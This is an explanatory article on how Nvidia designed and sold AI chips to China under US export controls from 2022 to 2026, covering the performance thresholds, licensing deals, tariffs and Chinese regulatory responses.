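# Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the sale of AI chips to China under US export controls, 2022 to 2026

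## The US chip limits and the processors Nvidia designed to fit them

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before they ship the most powerful AI processors to China. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs many of those processors, responded by making weaker versions for Chinese customers. The US government then tightened the limits, Nvidia redesigned its chips, and from 2025 the two negotiated over individual chips. Jensen Huang, who founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, has led the company throughout, except for the eleven days in November 2026 between his resignation and his reinstatement.

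ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI accelerators, or GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games), suit training and running AI models because they do many calculations at once. A language model is billions of numbers arranged in grids. Training adjusts those numbers, running the model uses them to produce text, and both consist mostly of multiplying grids together. Companies buy accelerators by the thousand and connect them. Performance depends on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip fetches data from its own memory) and interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips). US rules have been based on some of these speeds but not others, and Nvidia designed its China chips around that difference.

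China was a big customer. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2023 that sales to China and other newly restricted destinations had made up about 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue. Even Chinese firms that promote domestic chips in public often rely on Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, partly because rivals such as Huawei's Ascend lag in software. Jay Puri ran Nvidia's worldwide sales when the controls began. Harvey Jones, who became the company's first chair in November 2026, acknowledged in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

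The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It keeps a list of sensitive products sorted by technical characteristics. If a chip matches an entry and the destination requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one, and BIS approves or refuses with input from other agencies, as BIS agent Fox explained in a *Criminal Complaint* (2025). For advanced AI chips bound for China, BIS started from a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban.

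### The 2022 test, and how to fail half of it

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), mainly on the grounds that AI and supercomputers help China's military with battlefield decisions, missile design and nuclear weapons work. It also cited surveillance of citizens. The rule covered a chip only if it met both of two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second in both directions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, also had to be at least 4,800.

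The A100, then Nvidia's established data-centre chip, only just reached these limits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip needed a licence under this entry only if it met both conditions. Nvidia therefore kept the A100's arithmetic speed, slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the much faster H100, from the Hopper generation, cutting its links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who worked with the H800, reports that the chip also had reduced performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation needs but AI training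 hardly uses. Accounts of the H800 often leave this out and describe the slower links as the only change.

The slow links made it harder to train large models, which have to be spread over many chips. One standard method, tensor parallelism, splits individual multiplications across chips, which then have to swap partial results constantly. DeepSeek avoided that method in training. Its engineers fitted each server with eight fast network cards to recover some of the lost bandwidth, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was still in transit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company used this approach to train its flagship model on 2,048 H800s.

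### The 2023 test

BIS had lost faith in the interconnect condition a year before that report came out. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023 with a general effective date of 17 November, the agency wrote that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule removed interconnect speed from the definition of a restricted chip, as the National Law Review states outright. (The agency's own commentary muddies this, since it tells one commenter that BIS "retains" the transfer-rate parameter. The new entry for advanced chips contains no such parameter. One survives in a lower category with far lighter controls.)

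Two measures took over. Total processing performance, or TPP, tidies up the 2022 calculation:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. The operations per second advertised on a datasheet already include that doubling, so a reader can multiply them directly by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest product counts. The operations-per-second figure must be the "dense" one, which does not assume that the chip can skip zeros.

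Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The rule combines the two measures in two tiers:

- **Upper tier:** TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Lower tier:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For data-centre chips in the lower tier, exporters could notify BIS and wait 25 days instead of applying for a full licence. Data-centre chips in the upper tier required a full licence, and both of Nvidia's China products were in that tier. The A800 scored 4,992, and the H800, which could perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, scored 15,832.

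The density limit is meant to stop manufacturers from getting around the performance limit by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had divided an H100, with its 814 square millimetres of silicon, into four separate chips, each would have scored 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could have wired four of them back together. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would still have been 19.4, more than three times the density limit. Customers can still buy many slow chips, but the manufacturer has to use a lot of silicon for each one.

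### The H20 and the H200, worked through

That is more or less a description of the H20, which Nvidia had ready within weeks. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

The lower tier's first line begins at 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below it, a little over one percent. Dividing the chip's score by the same 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, which matches the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) and is below the 3.2 required for the second line to apply. If Nvidia had let the chip run two percent faster, the first line would have applied, because it requires a density of only 1.6.

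The H200, which Nvidia did not design for China, shows the distance between the two. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes zero-skipping. The dense figure, which SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives, is 1,979:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

So the H200 exceeds both upper-tier limits more than threefold, and outscores the H20 by a factor of 6.7.

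By this measure the H20 looks severely limited, and it largely is for training, but not for running models. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, calculated that one of Nvidia's new China chips would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, which Washington had banned from export to China.

The explanation is memory bandwidth. A model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the prompt, handling many words in parallel, and the speed of this stage depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece. For each piece, the chip has to read a large share of the model's numbers from memory again but does little arithmetic on each, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on memory bandwidth. TPP does not take memory into account, and Nvidia gave the H20 4.0 terabytes per second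 of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) quantifies this for a large DeepSeek model running on 16 H20s. Writing answers for 64 users at once takes about 11 operations for every byte read from memory. The H20 can perform 74 operations per byte and the H100 about 590, so nearly all of the H100's extra capacity sits idle. Memory speed therefore limits both chips, and the H20 should write about 19 percent faster because its memory is 19 percent faster. That is close to the SemiAnalysis figure. These are upper limits calculated from datasheets, not measured speeds. The H100 should be faster at reading long prompts, which depends more on arithmetic, because it can perform nearly seven times as many operations.

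Nvidia also restored the faster interconnect on the H20. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* listed it at 900 gigabytes per second, up from 400 on the A800, though the details were unconfirmed. BIS had stopped testing interconnect speed, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to reduce it.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

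### The B30A

Between those two decisions, Nvidia sought to sell a newer chip in China. In August 2025, press reports described the B30A, a chip for China from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. It would have one piece of silicon instead of the two joined in a single package in full-size Blackwell data-centre chips. Trump said that month that he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance reduced by 30 to 50 percent.

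*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives the full-size Blackwell B300 about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and about 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A chip with half of each would have a TPP of about 18,000, roughly seven and a half times the H20's, and about the same memory bandwidth as the H20. Its legal TPP could be higher, because Blackwell chips also calculate with 4-bit numbers and the rule uses the highest result.

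The A800, H800 and H20 each fell below a published limit, but the B30A was at nearly four times the upper limit, so its sale in China depended entirely on political approval. Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed chip purchases at their October 2025 summit, but not the most advanced Blackwell chips. In early November the White House refused to allow sales of the B30A, according to press reports at the time.

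The refusal seems inconsistent with the H200 approval a month later. At 8 bits, half a B300 does arithmetic only about 14 percent faster than an H200, and it has less memory bandwidth. It differs more clearly in its newer design and its 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks. Blackwell data-centre chips stayed off limits in 2026. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried Chinese firms had obtained the chips through overseas subsidiaries, and that new guidance was meant to close that gap.

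| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Legal status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H800 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Below the 2023 limits; US halted sales April 2025, relented July 2025 |
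| B30A | about 2,250 (8-bit) | 18,000 or more | about 4 TB/s | Not announced | Proposed 2025; US refused November 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Over the limits; US opened licensed sales December 2025; Nvidia stopped selling November 2026 |

*The B30A figures are half those of the B300. Interconnect figures add both directions.*

### The RTX Pro cards

Nvidia also had more modest products to offer. The RTX Pro 6000D is a cut-down version of a Blackwell card for workstations and servers. It uses graphics memory, the kind in gaming cards, instead of the stacked high-bandwidth memory in the H20 and H200. Graphics memory is cheaper but slower, so the card lacks the fast memory that made the H20 good at running models. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation graphics card. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, treated compliant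 cards and chips rented abroad as China's two remaining routes to Nvidia computing power, and found both running short in November 2026.

### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia clearly aimed at the limits. Its chip scored 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400, and Patel and colleagues described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". People disagree about whether there is anything wrong with this.

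In Nvidia's defense, a numerical limit defines what manufacturers may sell. BIS set its limits after consulting industry, said it wanted focused controls that left civilian trade alone, and could have chosen lower limits. When one commenter argued in 2023 that companies' compliance departments made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". BIS meant this as a reason to write better rules, but it also fairly describes what Nvidia did.

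However, the same document says that BIS added performance density "to prevent technical workarounds", and the agency clearly regarded the earlier China chips as a loophole in its controls. Anyone who judges the rule by its purpose will conclude that Nvidia built three successive chips to preserve as much as possible of what the government was trying to withhold.

The charge fits some of these chips better than others. BIS's main stated aim in 2023 was to keep China from training advanced models with military uses. The H800 defeated that aim almost completely, since it matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic and lost only link speed, which good engineering could partly replace. The H20 was 85 percent slower at that arithmetic, which was what BIS cared about most. It strained the rule's purpose because it ran models well, a use that BIS mentioned as a concern ("development and deployment")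 but left out of its formula. That omission has come to matter more since 2023, because developers now train models partly by having them write out huge numbers of trial answers, which the H20 does well.

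## US licences for the H20 and H200, and the government's share of the sales

The H20 fell below every limit in the 2023 rule, but US export regulations also allow BIS to tell a single company that a particular product now needs a licence, without changing the published rule. The government sent Nvidia such a notice on 9 April 2025. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the notice covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The 2023 test for data-centre chips did not count either kind of bandwidth.

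The requirement applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters in any of them. Nvidia said the government was worried that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China, or divert them to one. A supercomputer splits one large calculation among thousands of processors that keep exchanging results, so fast links and fast memory are valuable even if each chip is slow at arithmetic. Nvidia did not mention any government concern about the chips being used to run language models, a task at which the H20 could outperform the H100.

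The wording also ruled out Nvidia's usual response, a redesign to get under the limit, because that would have meant slowing the H20's memory and links, which were the reasons to buy it. Nellis and Freifeld reported on 15 April, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, faced the same restriction on its MI308. That day, Nvidia warned investors that the H20 decision would cost it up to $5.5 billion.

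### The charge and the lost sales

That $5.5 billion was Nvidia's estimate of what it would lose on the H20s and parts it had in stock, and on the components and manufacturing capacity it had promised to buy from suppliers. A company records unsold stock at roughly what it cost to make. If it no longer expects to recover that amount, it has to reduce the recorded value and count the reduction, called a write-down, as an expense.

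Nvidia (2025) reported on 28 May that the final charge was $4.5 billion. Kress explained that the company had reused some of the materials. The charge still reduced Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of its products) for the quarter from about 71 percent to about 61 percent.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, all before the new licence requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter, bringing the lost revenue to about $10.5 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to that total would count the cost of the chips twice, because Nvidia would have used up the stock in making those sales.

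Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but it sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, so it reversed $180 million of its earlier write-down.

### The July reversal

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant H20 licences.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to allow sales to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said American negotiators had used the H20 as a bargaining chip in trade talks in Geneva and London. A month earlier, he had told senators that the government was not trading chips for rare earths.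 *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, also treats the April licence requirement as leverage in the tariff dispute.

The trade explanation is hard to reconcile with the one given in April, that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A supply of magnets did not make that less likely by the summer. Lutnick's argument at least concerned the chip itself, but it relied on the H20's low computing power, whereas the April notice was about its memory and interconnect.

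### The 15 percent arrangement

Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and BIS began issuing H20 licences two days later, according to press reports. Under the terms reported that weekend, Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would do the same for the MI308. Trump confirmed the arrangement on 11 August, saying he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down.

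The share applied to revenue, so Nvidia would have owed it regardless of profit. In late August Kress told analysts that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

No regulation required the payment. Kress said on the same call that officials had said they expected 15 percent but had not published a rule requiring it, and Nvidia warned investors that such a request could expose the company to lawsuits. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. A published rule would have had to name the government's authority to collect the money, and it is hard to see what that could have been.

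The Constitution is the larger obstacle. It provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has read the clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), exporters had paid a harbour maintenance charge set at a small percentage of the value of their cargo. The government called the charge a user fee, but the Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port. A 15 percent share of H20 revenue would also depend on value, and it would not pay for any service.

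The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, poses a narrower obstacle by prohibiting the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application.

Defenders of the arrangement argued that because Nvidia and AMD had agreed to it, their payments were not a tax that the government had "laid" on them. But the government could withhold the licences, and a company that refused to pay stood to lose the whole market. The 2018 statute also makes no exception for applicants who are willing to pay. The arrangement was better protected in practice, because Nvidia and AMD had the clearest standing to challenge it in court and both wanted the licences.

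Nvidia probably never paid the government anything. On its earnings call, Nvidia reported H20 revenue of only about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025, because Beijing was discouraging purchases. Even if all of that came from licensed Chinese buyers, the government's 15 percent would have been about $7.5 million. In a quarterly filing the following August, Nvidia (2026) described the licences without mentioning any payment to the government, and wrote that it had been "unable to sell our H20 inventory" because of Chinese restrictions.

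### The H200 rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the sales. ABC News notes that Trump called the payment a tariff, which proved fairly accurate. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

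This time the government published a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, and the bureau could still refuse one, but case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial for some chips.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is comfortably inside both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

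2,615 × 8 = 20,920

That is within half a percent of the ceiling. BIS seems to have started from two existing chips and drawn the limits around them.

Under the volume limit, an exporter may send China at most half as much computing power, in chips of a given model, as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The American total runs from the model's launch to the date of the application, which loosens the limit for chips already on the market. Nvidia could count all its American sales of the H200 since 2024. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero, which rules out the B30A as Nvidia reportedly planned it.

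Nvidia also has to certify that exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that making the exported chips will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This may be harder to satisfy because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, and American customers wanted more Blackwells than Nvidia could supply.

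Other conditions concern the buyer. Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or rent time on them remotely. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have parent companies in, eight countries including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone not disclosed in the licence application unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba, which has often let anyone download its Qwen models, from doing the same with a model trained on its H200s.

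Finally, before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory with headquarters there has to check that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory can test a sample. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### Why chips from Taiwan go through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, close to the Chinese mainland, so sending the chips across the Pacific and back for testing makes little commercial sense. But the rule leaves Nvidia no practical alternative. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) points out that only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. An application to ship the chips directly from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. The rule also requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which excludes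 the foreign-trade zones where importers can hold goods without paying duty.

Once the chips arrive in the United States, the government can tax them as imports. On 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff covers a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers that re-export goods can often reclaim the duty through a refund called drawback. EY (2026) reports that the proclamation does not allow drawback on these chips, so the government keeps the money.

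Charging an import duty avoids much of the objection to the 15 percent plan, because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and presidents have used it to impose tariffs. The duty also does not look like a licence fee, because it is due when the chips enter the country, whatever happens to the licence application.

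The tariff still looks like an export tax collected at an earlier point, and a court that looked past its form might treat it as one. The government requires the chips to enter the country only because they are going to China, and it taxes them because they will not stay. Whether Section 232 authorises the tariff is a separate question, because chips that stop in the United States only for testing do not obviously threaten its security by being imported. The proclamation's justification, as EY summarises it, is that the tariff applies to imports that do not help build up the American technology supply chain.

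The order of events supports the critics. Trump announced the 25 percent share on 8 December, two weeks before the commerce secretary delivered the report on which the tariff formally rests, on 22 December, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* examined whether Section 232 and the export-control statute permit the arrangement, and noted that members of Congress were divided over it. The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15 percent plan, which had no published legal authority, but it might not survive a lawsuit.

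Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to in future.

### Licences, deliveries and the halt

The government began granting H200 licences in February 2026. Nvidia said in its August filing that they covered "small amounts" for specific Chinese customers, and it took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments as demand shrank. By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers. They included Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Ten full allowances would total a million chips, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's "small amounts".

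Few of the chips arrived at first. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington was licensing a wider group of buyers but that deliveries remained negligible. According to Caixin, Kessler said that month that deliveries had begun in very small numbers. Nvidia said that Hopper data-centre chips shipped to China accounted for less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, which means less than $890 million.

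Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. This was about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. If the value declared at the border matched the sale price, the tariff on those chips would have been about $600 million, so the H200 arrangement probably raised substantial revenue for the government, which the H20 plan had not done.

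On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, interim chief executive Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia had also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

There are at least two plausible explanations. One is that Nvidia would have had little reason to send more chips, because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports and, according to a report cited by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. Caixin instead saw the decision as a sign that the new management was more cautious about China than Huang had been. The timing fits, but forecasting no sales would also have been sensible under Huang. A withdrawal of US permission seems less likely, since Deccan Chronicle reported that Nvidia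 had stopped despite having Washington's approval.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. By early December there was no public sign that Nvidia had resumed the shipments.

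## How Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia chips, and what Nvidia earned

A US licence allows Nvidia to ship a chip to China, but Chinese officials can still block it and customers can decline to buy it. In August 2026 Nvidia wrote that it could not offer a competitive product for wide sale to Chinese data centres "with the approval from both the USG and the Chinese government". By then, several Chinese agencies had acted against its chips, each under its own powers. They published very few of their instructions, so much of what follows relies on press reports citing unnamed sources.

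### The security summons

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia. It told the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways into the chip) in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. The CAC said it did so because American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry location tracking, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

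A bill called the Chip Security Act would indeed have required location checks on exported AI chips, and a White House plan published eight days before the summons recommended exploring them. But proposals to add location tracking suggest, if anything, that the chips did not already have it. The CAC did not name the experts or publish any technical evidence, such as a test result or an example of an H20 that had reported its position or switched itself off.

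Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the allegation in a blog post, writing that Nvidia chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would be "a gift to hackers". He was arguing against some American officials, who wanted such functions, as much as against Beijing.

Outsiders cannot easily check the denial either. An H100-class chip has about 80 billion transistors and runs Nvidia software that customers cannot fully inspect. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", but proving that such a complex device has no hidden function is very hard, so the CAC could keep the question open indefinitely.

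Location checks do not need a backdoor, though. Software that a customer knowingly installs can estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional service of this kind.

The summons hurt sales even without evidence. Nvidia told investors that the government's public questions had discouraged customers from buying the H20.

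### Purchasing guidance and customs checks

In August 2025, according to press reports, Chinese officials asked large technology companies to justify their H20 orders and urged them to avoid the chip, especially in government-related work. The *Financial Times* reported that the officials were acting partly in response to Lutnick's remark that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which some Chinese leaders found insulting.

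That November, Kress told analysts that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". She blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Nvidia put its total revenue under the H20 licences at about $60 million, far below the $2 billion to $5 billion that Kress had thought possible for a single quarter.

The RTX Pro 6000D is clearer evidence of a Chinese refusal, because Nvidia had designed the card to need no US licence. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. Regulators had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors now matched the Nvidia products that US rules allowed. Huang said he was disappointed, and that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. The order may have cost Nvidia less than those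 plans suggest, since Reuters had reported a day earlier that demand for the card was weak and that some large companies thought it expensive for its performance.

Press reports in October said that Chinese customs officers were inspecting imports at major ports, at first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D and then for any advanced chip that might have entered in breach of US controls. Customs had previously largely ignored such chips if the importer paid the duty. The smuggled chips also competed with Chinese ones, so China was now helping to enforce an American ban that it objected to.

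In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter rule for data centres that had received state money. New projects had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The rule did not cover private companies that paid for their own data centres, so the informal guidance remained the main restraint on Nvidia's biggest Chinese customers.

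### The Mellanox conditions

The antitrust case goes back to 2019, before the chip controls existed, when Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox for about $7 billion. Mellanox was an Israeli-American maker of the network equipment that connects servers in data centres. Both companies sold in China, so they needed approval from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the Chinese antitrust authority. SAMR was concerned that Nvidia, which dominated accelerators, could push customers into buying its network equipment too.

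SAMR approved the deal in April 2020 with conditions. Nvidia could not force customers to buy accelerators and network equipment together, or treat customers who bought them separately any worse. It had to keep its products working with rivals' equipment and keep supplying China with both kinds of product on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

From October 2022, US law made that last promise very hard to keep. Nvidia could no longer freely sell the H100 in China. If it sold the H800 instead, Chinese customers received a worse product than Americans did, but treating them equally would have broken US law.

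SAMR opened an investigation on 9 December 2024, a week after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls again. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the antimonopoly law and the 2020 conditions. It published only a few lines and did not explain what Nvidia had done wrong. Nvidia has since told investors that SAMR found it had discriminated unfairly against customers in China by obeying US export controls, which required it to offer "degraded products". That account comes from the company under investigation, but it fits the wording of the conditions.

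The US rule for the H200 makes the conflict worse because it limits volume and protects American orders, which forces Nvidia to favour American customers. SAMR could decide that "reasonable" terms take into account what a supplier's own government forbids, but it has not said so.

China's antimonopoly law allows fines of up to 10 percent of the previous year's sales for a merger that harms competition, and far smaller fines for one that does not. Ten percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue would be about $2 billion if SAMR counted only sales to customers with headquarters in China, and $21.6 billion if it counted worldwide sales. SAMR can also order a company to undo a merger. Nvidia has warned that its networking business, which now supplies the links in most of its large AI systems, could face restrictions.

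SAMR announced the finding while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, so it probably gave Beijing leverage. After Trump met Xi in October 2025, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. But Nvidia still listed the case as a risk in August 2026 and described what might happen "if" regulators reached a final conclusion against it. The initial six-year term of the 2020 conditions ended in April 2026, but that would not excuse an earlier violation.

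### Huang's visits

Huang travelled to China three times in 2025. In January he celebrated the lunar new year with Nvidia staff in several Chinese cities, while the heads of other large American technology companies attended Trump's inauguration.

The April visit was more political. Huang arrived in Beijing on 17 April, two days after Nvidia disclosed the new US licence requirement for the H20. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a state-backed business body, had invited him, and he told its chairman, Ren Hongbin, that China was a very important market for Nvidia. He also met He Lifeng, the vice premier who led trade talks with the United States. Chinese officials could do little for him at that point, because the US government was blocking the H20.

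By July the US government had reversed its position, and Huang was in Beijing when Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming. On 16 July he spoke at a supply-chain exhibition, partly in Chinese, and called China's open-source AI "a catalyst for global progress". Wang Wentao, the commerce minister, met him the next day and said he hoped Nvidia would provide Chinese customers with reliable, high-quality products.

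The CAC summoned Nvidia two weeks later. Wang's ministry promotes trade and investment, and its welcome evidently did not bind the CAC, which deals with security. Huang returned in January 2026, and during that trip Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, but hardly any arrived for months.

### The H200 in China

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026. But in mid-January, according to press reports, customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter China, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. The approvals reported later that month came with conditions. At the end of February, Nvidia still had no revenue from its H200 licence and did not know whether China would admit any of the chips.

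The first substantial deliveries came in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August 2026 that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so if ten companies each installed the 100,000 chips that Washington reportedly allowed them, the chips would need up to 700 megawatts, not including cooling.

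Officials also tried to control how companies used the chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Companies were to give priority to Chinese processors for running models.

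This makes industrial sense because Nvidia's advantage in links and software is greatest in training. Companies can move a finished model to a different chip more easily, and the large volume of work in running such models gives Chinese chipmakers steady orders. But Beijing is also steering American chips towards training, the use that BIS most wanted to prevent when it wrote the 2023 rule.

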